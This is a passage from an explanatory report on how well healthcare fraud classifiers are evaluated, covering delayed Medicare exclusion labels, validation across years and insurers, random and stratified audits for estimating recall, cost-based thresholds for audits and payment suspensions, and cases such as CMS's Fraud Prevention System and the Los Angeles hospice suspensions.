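| Year | Part B | Part D | Medical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 546 | No data | No data |
| 2013 | 403 | 465 | 323 |
| 2014 | 285 | 329 | 193 |
| 2015 | 175 | 224 | 119 |
| 2016 | 99 | 135 | 75 |

Herland and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline, including deterrence, better evasion by fraudsters and a shift in law enforcement's priorities. They do not mention delay, but their labelling method would produce a decline even if fraud stayed constant, because they label all of a provider's records from before the exclusion as fraudulent. If their copy of the list ran to the end of 2018, the 2012 data would include fraud labels for providers excluded from 2012 to 2018, while the 2016 data would include them only for providers excluded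 from 2016 to 2018.

If the same number of providers were excluded each year, and each had billed from 2012 until exclusion, the number of labels would fall by 57% between 2012 and 2016. In Part B it actually fell by 82%, so delay could explain much of the fall but perhaps not all of it.

Delays in excluding fraudulent providers also make a new classifier look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 providers in 2025, of whom 400 are committing fraud. If the government has excluded 20 of the 400 by the end of 2026 and 120 by the end of 2030, the measured precision will rise from 2% to 12%, although the true figure was always 40%. Developers therefore have to choose between older test years, which have more complete labels, and recent ones, which are closer to the conditions in which an insurer would use the model.

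### Training on earlier years and testing on 2016

Herland and colleagues trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient-boosted tree models on Medicare data from before 2016 and tested them on data from 2016. For comparison, they ran fivefold cross-validation within the earlier years. They repeated the experiment after removing some of the fraud records to see how well the models performed when known frauds were even rarer.

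The average AUC was higher on 2016 data (0.746) than in cross-validation (0.730), although a later year should be harder to predict. The table gives AUCs for models trained on all available fraudulent records, with legitimate records undersampled until 10% of the training data was fraudulent. The combined file covers only providers who appear in all three parts of the data.

| Data | Frauds in 2016 | Logistic regression, cross-validation | Logistic regression, 2016 | Random forest, cross-validation | Random forest, 2016 |
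|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part B | 99 | 0.819 | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.785 |
| Part D | 135 | 0.787 | 0.799 | 0.759 | 0.774 |
| Medical equipment | 75 | 0.744 | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.789 |
| Combined | 55 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.828 | 0.829 |

Herland and colleagues suggest that the models tested on 2016 did better because they trained on every earlier fraud, whereas each model in cross-validation trained on only four fifths of them. That probably matters when there are only 100 or 200 frauds to learn from. With more frauds, the effect seems small in the paper's own results. For logistic regression on Part B without undersampling, increasing the training frauds from 1,000 to 1,409 raised the AUC on 2016 by less than 0.001 and the cross-validated AUC by about 0.005. Cross-validation held back only about 280 frauds at a time, yet the gap between the two tests was 0.016.

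Chance is another possible explanation. With 99 frauds in the test data, an AUC of about 0.8 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way by a standard approximation, which is enough to cover even the random forest's drop on Part B. The researchers found the overall difference between the two tests statistically significant, but they treated 1,980 results on the 2016 data as separate observations. All of those results came from the same four test files, and repeating the training added no new frauds to them.

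The test on 2016 was also easier than a real forecast, because the researchers did not limit the training labels to those known at the end of 2015. The models could train on a doctor's 2015 record, labelled as fraud because of an exclusion in 2017, and then score the same doctor's 2016 record. The results are mildly encouraging about model performance after one year, but they do not show that a model trained in 2015 would have found new offenders in 2016.

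### Which training years work best

Adding older data provides more frauds to learn from, but the older patterns may be out of date. Leevy, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the relationship between time and predictive model maintenance*, tested this trade-off by training on different combinations of data from 2013, 2014 and 2015 and always testing on data from 2016. They tried five learning methods, each with the original class ratio and with five ratios produced by undersampling.

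| Data | Best model | Training years | AUC on 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part D | Logistic regression | 2015 | 0.817 |
| Medical equipment | Random forest | 2014–2015 | 0.787 |
| Combined | Logistic regression | 2015 | 0.874 |

None of the three best models used data from 2013, and Leevy and colleagues conclude that those data may be outdated. In an earlier experiment on Part B, they similarly found that the best model was trained on data from 2013 to 2015, not on the longer period that included 2012.

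The full results support a weaker conclusion. In four of the 15 pairings of learning method and data set, the best score came from training on all three years. For logistic regression on the combined file, training on all three years had the highest average score across class ratios, although the single best model used only 2015. The researchers picked each best model from 180 combinations by its score on the test data, which contained between 55 and 135 frauds, so luck could easily have decided between combinations with similar scores.

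The best training period included 2015 in all 15 pairings. Recent data may work better because billing had changed less by 2016. But a provider's 2016 record is also likely to look most like its 2015 record, so the advantage could partly come from recognising providers. Repeating the experiment with separate providers in training and testing would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Evidence from other insurers

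External validation means testing an existing model, unchanged, on data from a different source. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that the test can be meaningless if the new sample is too small, unrepresentative, or really a random part of the original data. Claims pose a further difficulty because doctors in different health systems use codes differently. *Development and validation of prediction models for stroke and myocardial infarction*, which predicts illness from insurance claims, recommends testing on data from a later period or another insurer, and checking that the data are comparable before using claims from another country.

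Few of the 33 fraud studies in Al-Ansary's review address external validation, and only three discuss whether their results would generalise. Most of the 33 used data from a single country, often China or the United States. Al-Ansary recommends testing models on claims from other health systems before using them on a large scale.

Baruah and colleagues' study shows that a good score at another insurer may reveal little. They used 109,193 claims, about 3% of them labelled as fraud, from Ayushman Bharat, an Indian government scheme that covers about 500 million people. They added ten columns based on rules insurers already use, such as whether a claim arrived late or the patient's sex did not fit the procedure. With these columns, XGBoost's recall rose from 81.9% to 93.5% and its precision from 62.0% to 89.4%.

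The 89.4% precision does not apply to the scheme's actual claims. The model's false-positive rate was 10.1%, so if 3% of claims were fraudulent, its precision would be only about 22%. The reported precision implies that about 48% of the test cases were fraudulent, which suggests that the researchers oversampled the frauds before splitting the data. Oversampling before the split can also inflate recall, so even 22% may be too high.

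The new columns may also overlap with the labels. The listed reasons for calling a claim fraudulent include late submission and a male patient claiming for childbirth, which are close to two of the ten rules. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reproducing the criteria used to label the claims. Baruah and colleagues trained their models on the Indian claims, so the study does not show whether a model trained elsewhere would work on them.

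It is hard to find a convincing example of a fraud classifier trained at one health insurer and tested unchanged at another. *Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost, Bi-GRU with attention* describes an external validation of insurance-claims models on about 200 records from Medicare's 2021 provider file. But that file has no fraud labels of its own, and if labelled fraud were as rare there as in the Part B data, 200 random records would usually contain none.

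A study of home health agencies comes closer, although it applies a model to new places rather than to a new insurer. In *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026) used the nine federal court districts where special strike forces prosecuted health-care fraud between 2009 and 2013. They counted an agency as fraudulent if a strike force had prosecuted it, and trained a model on those cases. They then used the model to predict which agencies in the other 85 districts a strike force would have prosecuted if one had worked there.

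Fraudulent agencies billed an estimated 3.4% of Medicare's home health spending in 2008, or about $520 million. The nine districts accounted for 40% of the spending but 65% of the fraudulent spending, which implies fraud rates of about 5.5% inside them and 2.0% elsewhere. Fraudulent agencies tended to treat healthier patients, provide unusually uniform care and receive patients from doctors who made very large numbers of referrals.

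The estimate for the other districts depends on fraud there being similar to fraud in the strike-force districts. If the strike forces went where a particular scheme was common, the model may have learned that scheme and missed others. No strike force worked in the other districts at the time, so there are no comparable prosecutions there to check the predictions against.

### Ranking hospitals without fraud labels

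A method that trains without fraud labels avoids some of these problems. *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025), the published version of the hospital-ranking study described earlier, takes this approach. It covers 2,207 hospitals and 7.3 million claims from 2017.

One of its three detectors compares each hospital with others that treat similar patients or provide similar kinds of care. Medicare pays for most hospital stays according to a billing group, which depends on the diagnoses and procedures that the hospital records. For each group, the detector takes the difference between the hospital's share of stays and its peers' share, multiplies it by the group's average price, and adds up the results:

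excess spending per stay = Σ price × (hospital's share − peers' share)

Suppose there are only two groups, a severe one that pays $12,000 per stay and a mild one that pays $7,000. If a hospital puts 30% of its stays in the severe group and its peers put 20% there, the excess is 0.1 × $12,000 − 0.1 × $7,000 = $500 per stay. The hospital may be upcoding, or its patients may be sicker than the peer comparison allows for.

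The three detectors produce eight rankings, because one of them uses five algorithms and the peer comparison uses two definitions of a peer. Shekhar and colleagues combine the rankings by repeated voting. The hospital that wins each round takes the next place in the final list and is left out of later rounds.

As in the earlier working paper, 21 of the 50 most suspicious hospitals appeared in Justice Department press releases about fraud. But the share of all hospitals named in such releases rose from about one in 20 to one in 12, so the gain over random selection fell from eightfold to 4.9-fold.

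The gain is smaller further down the list and averages about twofold over the whole ranking. It also shrinks when the researchers use other sets of patients. It was threefold when they excluded patients with any Medicare Advantage coverage, whose medical histories may be incomplete in the data. It was 1.4-fold for patients who arrived through the emergency room, who were less likely to have chosen their hospital. If the same share of hospitals was named in that test, a 1.4-fold gain means about six named hospitals in the top 50, compared with four expected by chance.

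Part of the gain may simply reflect the type of hospital ranked highly. Almost all are urban and they tend to have many patients, and the Justice Department also names urban hospitals more often than others. Comparing them with random urban hospitals of similar size would be a stricter test. The name matching is also loose, because a press release about a chain can count against every hospital with the chain's name.

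Even so, the result is valuable because the model was not trained on the press releases and so could not have memorised them. The method's main weakness is that it can miss fraud that most hospitals commit, because it looks for hospitals that differ from the rest. It also used only one year of billing, so whether it would work as well in later years is untested.

### Measuring missed fraud with random audits

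The tests described so far count only fraud that somebody has already found or suspected. In a random audit, the insurer picks claims by lottery, so each claim has a known chance of selection whether or not anyone suspects it.

Take a classifier that scores a million claims and flags 1,000 of them. Auditors check every flagged claim and find that 400 are fraudulent, so the precision is 40%. They then check 2,000 random claims from the 999,000 that the classifier did not flag, and find two frauds. The recall estimate takes four steps:

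1. The fraud rate in the random sample is 2 / 2,000, or 0.1%.
2. At that rate, the unflagged claims contain about 0.001 × 999,000 = 999 frauds.
3. The total number of frauds is then about 400 + 999 = 1,399.
4. The estimated recall is 400 / 1,399, or about 29%.

Without the random sample, the insurer would not know that it had probably missed more than 800 frauds in addition to the 400 it found.

An estimate based on only two frauds needs a confidence interval. The upper limit for the fraud rate is about 0.36%, the rate at which a sample of 2,000 would contain two or fewer frauds only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is about 0.012%, the rate at which it would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time. These limits correspond to about 3,600 and 120 missed frauds, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 10% (400 / 4,000) to 77% (400 / 520).

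Larger samples narrow the range, though slowly. The table assumes that auditors keep finding one fraud per 1,000 unflagged claims and that each audit costs $500.

| Random audits | Frauds found | 95% range for recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 10% to 77% | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 18% to 46% | $5 million |
| 50,000 | 50 | 23% to 35% | $25 million |

The estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of frauds in the sample. If auditors find k frauds, the 95% margin of error on the number of missed frauds is roughly 2/√k of the estimate. A 20% margin requires about 100 frauds, which means about 100,000 audits at this fraud rate. Even if 2,000 audits found no fraud, the true rate could still be about 3 in 2,000, which would put recall as low as 21%.

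CMS reviews a random sample of about 37,500 fee-for-service claims each year to measure improper payments. A sample of that size would be useful for estimating recall, but the reviewers check whether the paperwork supports the payment. They would need to do more, such as interview patients, to find invented visits with convincing records.

A single claim may also be too little evidence to judge a provider. If a doctor exaggerates one office visit in five, a random claim from that doctor has an 80% chance of being correct. Ten random claims would all be correct only about 11% of the time. An insurer that wants to know how many fraudulent providers it misses should therefore draw providers at random and then check several claims from each.

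### Concentrating audits where fraud is likely

Stratified sampling can make the same number of audits more informative. The insurer divides the unflagged claims into groups by fraud score, audits a different share of each group, and scales each group's result up to the group's full size.

In the example, suppose that 700 of the 999 missed frauds are among the 20,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores. The other 299 are spread over 979,000 claims. The best division of audits gives each group a number proportional to

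N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of claims in the group and p is its fraud rate. Here that means about 350 audits in the high-scoring group and 1,650 in the rest. The standard error of the estimated number of missed frauds falls from about 706 to 465, an improvement that would otherwise take 2.3 times as many audits.

The estimate of missed frauds still depends heavily on chance in the low-scoring group. Auditors would expect to find about 12 frauds among the 350 high-scoring claims, each representing about 57 frauds in that group. Among the 1,650 low-scoring claims they would usually find one fraud or none, but a single fraud there would represent 593. If they found 12 high-scoring frauds, they would estimate 686 missed frauds with no low-scoring fraud and nearly double that, 1,279, with one.

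An insurer that skips the low-scoring group because audits there find little fraud is assuming that the classifier is right about those claims. Frauds that the classifier cannot recognise are likely to be among them. The insurer has to choose the groups before the audits, using guesses about the fraud rates, so the actual gain may be smaller than in this example.

### When auditors disagree

The calculations above treat every audit result as correct, but Baruah and colleagues point out that detecting fraud is subjective and depends on the investigator's expertise. Even a low error rate matters a great deal in a random sample because nearly all the claims are legitimate. If auditors wrongly call one legitimate claim in 1,000 fraudulent, they will find about two "frauds" in 2,000 claims even when there are none. Auditors found the same number in the example, so the estimate of 999 missed frauds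 could be due entirely to their mistakes.

Having two auditors review the same claims independently gives some idea of the error rate, but overall agreement is a poor measure of it. If each auditor labels two of 2,000 claims fraudulent, and they choose different claims, they agree on 1,996 claims (99.8%) but on none of the suspected frauds. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about zero. Insurers should report how often auditors agree on the claims that at least one of them called fraudulent, and send those claims to a third reviewer.

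Auditors should not know which claims the classifier flagged. If they do, they may examine the flagged claims more closely and give the others the benefit of the doubt, which would raise measured precision and recall. Mixing flagged and random claims in the same queue and hiding the scores reduces this risk.

### A trial against existing selection rules

Insurers already choose which claims and providers to investigate, so beating random selection is a weak test of a classifier. Some existing methods are simple. In an interview that Shekhar and colleagues quote, the Justice Department described investigating doctors who order more cancer genetic tests than 99.9% of their peers. Other cases begin with insiders. Of the 449 press releases that named hospitals in the study, 55% mentioned a whistleblower and only 3% contained the word "data".

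A randomised trial can compare a classifier with these methods directly. The insurer randomly assigns providers to two groups, then uses the existing rules to select audits in one group and the classifier to select the same number in the other. The same auditors review all the cases without knowing how each was selected. The main outcome could be the number of proven frauds or the money recovered after appeals.

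Such a trial needs far fewer audits than an estimate of recall. If the existing rules have a precision of 30%, about 360 audits in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. This calculation assumes one case per provider, because claims from the same provider are not independent.

The insurer can also use the trial to compare the two methods' recall, though not to calculate either one. If the groups are large, random assignment gives them about the same amount of fraud, so if the classifier finds a third more frauds than the other method with the same number of audits, its recall is about a third higher. The insurer would not know whether recall had risen from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 40%, but it would know which method to use for its next round of audits.

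## What happens when a flag leads to an audit or a stopped payment

When a classifier wrongly flags an honest provider, an audit takes up some staff time, but if the insurer stops paying, the provider can go out of business. A classifier may therefore be accurate enough for choosing whom to audit but not for choosing whose payments to stop.

### From a risk score to a suspended payment

Since 2011, CMS has used the Fraud Prevention System (FPS), which looks for suspicious billing patterns and gives providers risk scores. GAO's *CMS's Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026) describes how five regional contractors follow up on leads from FPS, their own models, complaints and law enforcement. Their staff sort the leads and open cases on the providers they suspect of fraud. They may then interview patients, visit the provider's premises and review its claims by hand. If they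 find evidence of fraud, they refer the case to HHS OIG and can also recommend that CMS act against the provider.

CMS officials told GAO that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim solely because of data analytics, so a high score alone can't block a claim. FPS does deny some claims automatically, but it does so by applying payment rules. Actions that can follow an investigation target the provider, and the Congressional Research Service's *Program Integrity in the Medicare Hospice Benefit* (2026) explains how providers can contest most of them.

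| Action | What happens to payments | How the provider can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment review | CMS holds them until staff have checked the medical records | Send the records |
| Payment suspension | CMS withholds them during an investigation | Submit a rebuttal |
| Deactivation | Billing rights pause | Submit a rebuttal or correct the enrolment details |
| Revocation | Billing rights end, usually with a ban of one to ten years on re-enrolling | Ask for reconsideration, then appeal |

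The legal standard for suspending payments over suspected fraud is a "credible allegation of fraud", which Congress added in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide, *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts*, explains that the allegation can come from any source. The regulation's examples are hotline tips, claims data mining, and patterns found in audits, lawsuits and investigations. The list requires further evidence for hotline tips but not for data mining, and the definition sets no minimum probability of fraud. CMS must consult HHS OIG before deciding that an allegation is credible.

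CMS can suspend payments without warning if it believes notice would put Medicare's money at risk. It must consider every 180 days whether there is good cause to end the suspension. Suspensions should generally last no more than 18 months, but they can continue while HHS OIG or the Justice Department considers the case. The provider can't appeal to the agency but can send a rebuttal. The regulation allows at least 15 days for this, although Mondaq's *US Government Puts Fraud and Abuse Focus on Hospice Care in California* warns that contractors may allow less time. Foley & Lardner considers a rebuttal unlikely to succeed, and lawsuits often fail because the court lacks jurisdiction.

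If the investigation finds no overpayment, CMS releases the money, but an honest clinic may have to pay wages and rent without it for many months. If stopping payments would endanger patients' access to care, CMS can suspend just some of them or none. States have less discretion under Medicaid. A state must suspend all of a provider's Medicaid payments once it finds a credible allegation of fraud and an investigation is pending, unless it has good cause not to.

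### Cut-offs set by investigators' capacity

CMS investigated 7,701 Medicare providers for potential fraud in 2025, according to its annual report, *Crushing Fraud*. The Part B model described earlier would flag about 53,000 provider records a year at its published cut-off, nearly seven times as many. With a list that long, the number of available investigators determines how high a record must score to be investigated.

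The useful measure is then precision at k, the share of the k highest-scoring cases that are fraudulent, where k is the number of cases investigators can handle. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 providers, of whom 100 are fraudulent, and a classifier ranks them as follows.

| Audits (k) | Frauds found | Precision at k | Recall | Frauds per 100 additional audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 30% | 60 |
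| 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% | 85% | 3 |

The last column is the relevant one for an insurer deciding whether to hire more auditors. Going from 200 audits to 1,000 finds only 25 more frauds, so each additional fraud takes 32 audits to find, compared with an average of about 12 across all 1,000.

The number of frauds also limits precision at k. With 100 frauds in total, even a perfect ranking could not exceed 10% at 1,000 audits, so 8.5% is a very good result. When k is small, chance has a large effect on measured precision. Finding 30 frauds in 50 audits gives a precision of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%.

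Under this rule, only the order of the scores matters. But ranking providers by the probability of fraud may use auditors' time poorly when the recoverable sums differ. A 20% chance of recovering $500,000 is worth $100,000 on average, while an 80% chance of recovering $20,000 is worth $16,000. If both audits take the same time, the insurer should audit the less suspicious provider first.

### Cut-offs set by cost

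A capacity limit shows how many providers an insurer can audit, but not whether the last audit on the list is worthwhile. That depends on the cost of a false flag, C, and the benefit of a true one, B, both compared with taking no action. If the probability of fraud is p, the expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. The flag is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the threshold:

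p > C / (C + B)

Acting on a flag does more good than harm on average only if the probability of fraud is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% if acting on a false flag does as much harm as acting on a true one does good, and 90% if it does nine times as much harm.

Suppose a clinic bills an insurer $50,000 a month. An audit costs the insurer $5,000 and would recover $77,000 if the clinic is fraudulent, so B is $72,000. If the clinic is honest, the audit costs the insurer $5,000 and the clinic $3,000 in staff time, so C is $8,000.

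The insurer could also suspend payments during the six-month investigation, which would hold back $300,000. If the clinic is fraudulent and the insurer could have recovered $100,000 of that later anyway, the suspension saves $200,000. If the clinic is honest, it eventually gets its money, but in the meantime it may lay off staff, turn patients away or close. Say the expected harm is $600,000.

| | Audit | Payment suspension |
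|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the clinic is fraudulent (B) | $72,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost if the clinic is honest (C) | $8,000 | $600,000 |
| Threshold, C / (C + B) | 10% | 75% |

If a clinic has a 30% probability of fraud, the insurer should audit it and keep paying it. Suppose auditors find falsified records at 70% of fraudulent clinics and wrongly report them at 5% of honest ones. Such a finding multiplies the odds of fraud by 14, from 0.43 to 6, which raises the probability to 86% and justifies a suspension. If the auditors find nothing, the probability falls to about 12%.

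The suspension threshold depends heavily on whose costs the insurer counts. Wrongly suspending an honest clinic may cost the insurer only $10,000 in administration, because it would have owed the clinic the $300,000 anyway. With C at $10,000, the threshold drops from 75% to about 5%. Most of the harm falls on the clinic and its patients, so an insurer that considers only its own budget will suspend payments far too readily.

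The threshold also falls when more money is at risk. If a new equipment supplier suddenly bills $20 million and would vanish once paid, suspending payment is worthwhile once the probability of fraud reaches about 3%, assuming a mistake still costs $600,000. The insurer needs real probabilities for both calculations, so it must first correct any scores that resampling has raised.

### The case for acting before payment

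Under its older approach, which CMS calls "pay and chase", the agency paid claims, investigated some of them later and tried to recover the money. Providers had sometimes spent it and disappeared by then. Early results from FPS support the criticism that such money is hard to recover. According to an HHS OIG review quoted in GovForum (2025), the amount CMS could reasonably expect to recover or prevent was only about 10% of the savings FPS had identified from overpayments and law enforcement referrals in its second and third years.

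Stopping payments first worked much better against the urinary catheter scheme described earlier, where CMS says it blocked nearly all the payments. That case suited early action unusually well because the suppliers allegedly delivered nothing, so few genuine patients could lose care. Since 2023, FPS and some contractors have analysed claims earlier in processing to catch sudden jumps in billing before payment.

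Missed fraud can harm patients as well as cost money. A person who chooses hospice care under Medicare gives up treatment meant to cure the terminal illness. If a fraudulent hospice enrols someone without consent, that person may therefore have trouble getting Medicare to pay for ordinary treatment. Associated Press' *California and the federal government battle over hospice fraud* (2026) describes victims losing coverage and care. B should include these harms, which lower the threshold for acting.

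Stopping a suspect claim before payment leaves little time to check it. According to Guidehouse, a consultancy, Medicare's fee-for-service programme receives four to five million claims a day and has a 14-day window before electronic payment. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce several thousand false flags a day.

### What evaluations of the Fraud Prevention System measured

In 2012, a year after the launch, GAO found that CMS had not reviewed whether FPS was effective and recommended that the agency set measurable targets. Later evaluations concentrated on savings and distinguished "identified" savings, such as all the overpayments that contractors asked providers to return, from "adjusted" savings, which estimate what Medicare kept or got back.

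HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Identified Millions in Medicare Savings* certified $210.7 million in identified savings and $54.2 million in adjusted savings for the system's second year, a return of $1.34 for each dollar spent. HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* certified $454.0 million in identified savings and $133.2 million in adjusted savings for the third year, a return of $2.84. The system appears to have paid for itself, but adjusted savings were less than a third of identified savings in both years. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment Fourth Implementation Year* opens with the larger kind of figure, $654.8 million identified or prevented in 2015.

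GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) reports that 22% of the contractors' Medicare fraud investigations in fiscal year 2016 began with leads from the Fraud Prevention System (FPS). Investigations that FPS started or supported led to payment suspensions for 90 providers, with estimated savings of $6.7 million. Contractors said the system helped them find and sort suspects faster but generally did not speed up evidence gathering. CMS had not tracked the data needed to check how FPS affected the timing of investigations.

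GAO's 2026 report gives the results for fiscal years 2022 to 2024.

| Action | Providers or referrals | Linked to FPS | Estimated savings | Linked to FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment recoveries | 6,825 | 2,482 | $652 million | $304 million |
| Payment suspensions | 1,160 | 423 | $2,579 million | $1,073 million |
| Revocations and deactivations | 569 | 164 | $7,962 million | $505 million |
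| Referrals accepted by law enforcement | 709 | 328 | $554 million | $176 million |

CMS estimates that its contractors' fraud cases prevented $11.9 billion in payments, of which about $2.1 billion, or 17%, came from cases linked to FPS. That share may overstate the system's contribution, because CMS counts a case as linked if FPS information was an input to the lead, whether or not it materially helped the investigation. Around $7 billion of the total came from 2024 revocations with no FPS link, mostly in the catheter case. GAO did not independently check the estimates.

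The report does not give the share of FPS leads that proved false, although CMS tracks the leads from each model and the actions that follow. The savings also do not measure how much fraud FPS missed, or how many of the same providers investigators would have caught without it. In GovCIO Media's *CMS Using Analytics, Machine Learning to Fight Fraud*, CMS official Raymond Wedgeworth says a "pretty high percentage" of leads from predictive models were true positives, but gives no number. He also warns of an "infinite loop", in which models trained on past cases keep finding the same kinds of fraud.

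Trained classifiers are only part of the system. Wedgeworth describes logistic regression alongside peer comparisons and simple rules, such as one that catches providers who bill for more than 24 hours in a day. GAO confirms that some current models use machine learning but says none of Medicare's fraud detection uses generative AI. Health professionals help design the models so that, for example, a seasonal illness does not make a doctor look suspicious. Guidehouse describes AI risk scores that sort incoming claims for review or immediate action, whereas GAO says the models generally assess providers rather than individual claims. Neither account shows how many actions began with a trained classifier.

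### Fifty Medicaid providers in 88 days

In March 2025, CMS set up a Medicare unit in which data analysts, investigators, lawyers and clinicians examine suspicious billing together. A CMS official says in Nextgov's *CMS seeks to expand tech-driven fight against Medicaid fraud* (2026) that the team can spot jumps in billing as claims come in. In 2025, the unit's work led to suspensions for 249 providers and suppliers, and CMS later revoked the billing rights of 127 of them. Some of the other cases may still have been open, and revocation does not prove fraud, so this 51% revocation rate is not a measure of precision.

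A similar unit for Medicaid, the Medicaid Fraud War Room, started work on 23 April 2026. In July, CMS (2026) announced that the unit had identified 50 high-risk providers in 88 days and "stopped" more than $203 million in potentially improper payments. HHS OIG had notified 42 of the providers that it intended to exclude them, and states had acted against 15. Seven providers were in both groups.

The $203 million is the amount that Medicaid had paid these 50 providers since January 2025. Medical Economics' *Medicaid Fraud War Room flags $203 million* (2026) notes that the actions recovered no funds. Some of the payments may have been for genuine care. CMS named no providers or states, according to Becker's *CMS Medicaid fraud unit flags 50 providers, $203M in payments*, so outsiders cannot check the cases.

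CMS says "advanced data analytics" identified the providers, but has not said whether these included a trained classifier. *CMS fraud unit flags 50 Medicaid providers in first 88 days* (Physicians Practice, 2026) describes a search for billing outliers, which the unit then passes to HHS OIG and the states. In the one example CMS gives, in *Medicaid Fraud War Room* (2026), a laboratory received $4.5 million in 2025 for repeating a once-in-a-lifetime genetic test on 520 patients. A simple rule that counts tests per patient would find this without a classifier. Human reviewers then checked the medical records and found that some were false and that the tests were not medically necessary.

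### The Los Angeles hospice suspensions

In April 2026, CMS suspended payments to 447 hospices and 23 home health agencies in the Los Angeles area. By 13 May the total had reached 773 hospices and 23 agencies, with $70 million withheld, according to CMS (2026). CMS says these businesses accounted for $1.4 billion in Medicare spending the previous year. CMS administrator Mehmet Oz said in The Washington Times (2026) that the agency made about 1,000 suspensions nationally in the first half of 2026, compared with 537 in all of 2025.

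The April suspensions apparently came from an outlier rule. Home Health Line's *CMS contractor suspending hospice payments based on discharge rates* (2026) reports that they were related to each hospice's live discharge rate, the share of patients who leave hospice care alive. Medicare's hospice benefit is for people whom doctors expect to live six months or less, so a high rate may mean that a hospice enrols people who are not dying. But doctors' forecasts can be wrong, and patients are free to leave at any time. Industry experts did not know what rate triggered a suspension.

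A rule like this is particularly unreliable for small hospices. Suppose an honest hospice discharges 20% of its patients alive on average, and CMS suspends any hospice with a rate of 50% or more. A hospice with ten discharges a year has about a 3% chance of reaching that rate by luck, while one with 100 discharges has practically no chance. A minimum number of patients, or a statistical adjustment for small hospices, would reduce the problem. CMS has not published enough about its rule to show whether it includes either.

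Delfin (2026) reports in *$1.3 Billion Frozen in Sweeping California Hospice Fraud Crackdown* that Oz has claimed "at least half" of Los Angeles hospices are frauds. If exactly half were fraudulent, and a rule were four times as likely to suspend a fraudulent hospice as an honest one, 80% of its suspensions would be correct. That exceeds the 75% threshold in the clinic example, but about 155 of the 773 suspended hospices would still be honest.

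One of them may have been the hospice in a Washington Post story that the newsletter govintegrity retells in *Why Aggressive Fraud Enforcement Keeps Catching the Wrong People*. The hospice cared for a few patients at a time, had a quality rating of nine out of ten and had received no formal complaint in five years, but it closed after CMS stopped paying. These facts make fraud less likely but don't rule it out. The newsletter claims that CMS selected hospices because they were in a market full of fraud, which conflicts with the report about discharge rates.

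The suspensions also left many suspicious hospices in place. *In LA County, hospice fraud warning signs persist* (Schrank, 2026) analysed thousands of public records and found high live discharge rates and hospices clustered in buildings with no signs. As of August, it was unclear whether CMS had suspended honest hospices or reduced access to care. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could require CMS to report on both.

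### Fifteen providers in New Mexico

In June 2013, New Mexico wrongly suspended Medicaid payments to 15 organisations that provided mental health and addiction treatment. A consulting firm had audited their claims and estimated about $36 million in overpayments, and the state treated its findings as credible allegations of fraud. Because people did the audit without machine learning, the case is evidence about the consequences of suspensions but not about the accuracy of classifiers.

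The state brought in five Arizona companies to take over the care. By the end of 2016, its attorney general had cleared all 15 organisations of fraud, though not of every billing error, but several had already closed. Many patients had to change therapists, and some stopped treatment.

### Whether explanations and human review correct false flags

Human review helps most when reviewers collect evidence that the classifier did not use. A reviewer who looks only at the billing totals the classifier used will tend to suspect the same provider for the same reason. Medical records, interviews and site visits provide more independent evidence. In 2023, CMS visited more than 7,000 hospices to check that they were operating, and then considered action against nearly 400.

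Even good reviewers cannot make up for a classifier's very low precision. Suppose they uphold 90% of true flags and wrongly uphold 20% of false ones. If 300 of 1,000 flags are true, the reviewers uphold 270 true flags and 140 false ones, so precision rises from 30% to 66%. If only ten of the 1,000 are true, they uphold nine true flags and 198 false ones, so precision rises from 1% to only about 4%. Reviewers would need to be much stricter, or the insurer would have to send them only the highest-scoring claims.

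The timing of the review also matters. In Los Angeles, the suspensions began before the contractor had finished its investigation, and it could request medical records afterwards. CMS has used a gentler method with new hospices in four states, holding their payments while staff review every claim. By the end of 2025, 817 hospices had been through this process, and by April 2026 CMS had revoked the enrolment of more than 200. Reviewing each claim is slower, but it lets an honest hospice get paid for the claims it can support.

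An explanation of the flag can help a provider correct some errors. If a notice says that a doctor orders five times as many tests as other general practitioners, the doctor can reply that the practice specialises in kidney disease, so the comparison group is wrong. But the explanation only shows why the score was high, and the same billing pattern can come from fraud or from unusual patients. Providers may also never see the explanation, because suspension notices often say little about their basis, according to govintegrity. Tillipman (2026) told Congress that AI can strengthen fraud detection only with safeguards such as transparency and an opportunity to appeal.

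Little direct evidence exists on how many false flags these safeguards correct. A 2025 CMS competition for explainable AI tools that find suspicious Medicare claims drew more than 250 entries. CMS named a winner in its published summary but did not report there whether the explanations helped investigators reject false flags.

Successful appeals could provide a partial measure of mistaken flags. CMS said in its first report on FPS, *Fraud Prevention System* (2012), that it was still evaluating whether to adjust its savings for legitimate services and for claims overturned on appeal. Providers cannot appeal payment suspensions, so suspensions produce no such record. CMS could still count how many suspended providers its investigators later clear, and how many of those have closed by then.
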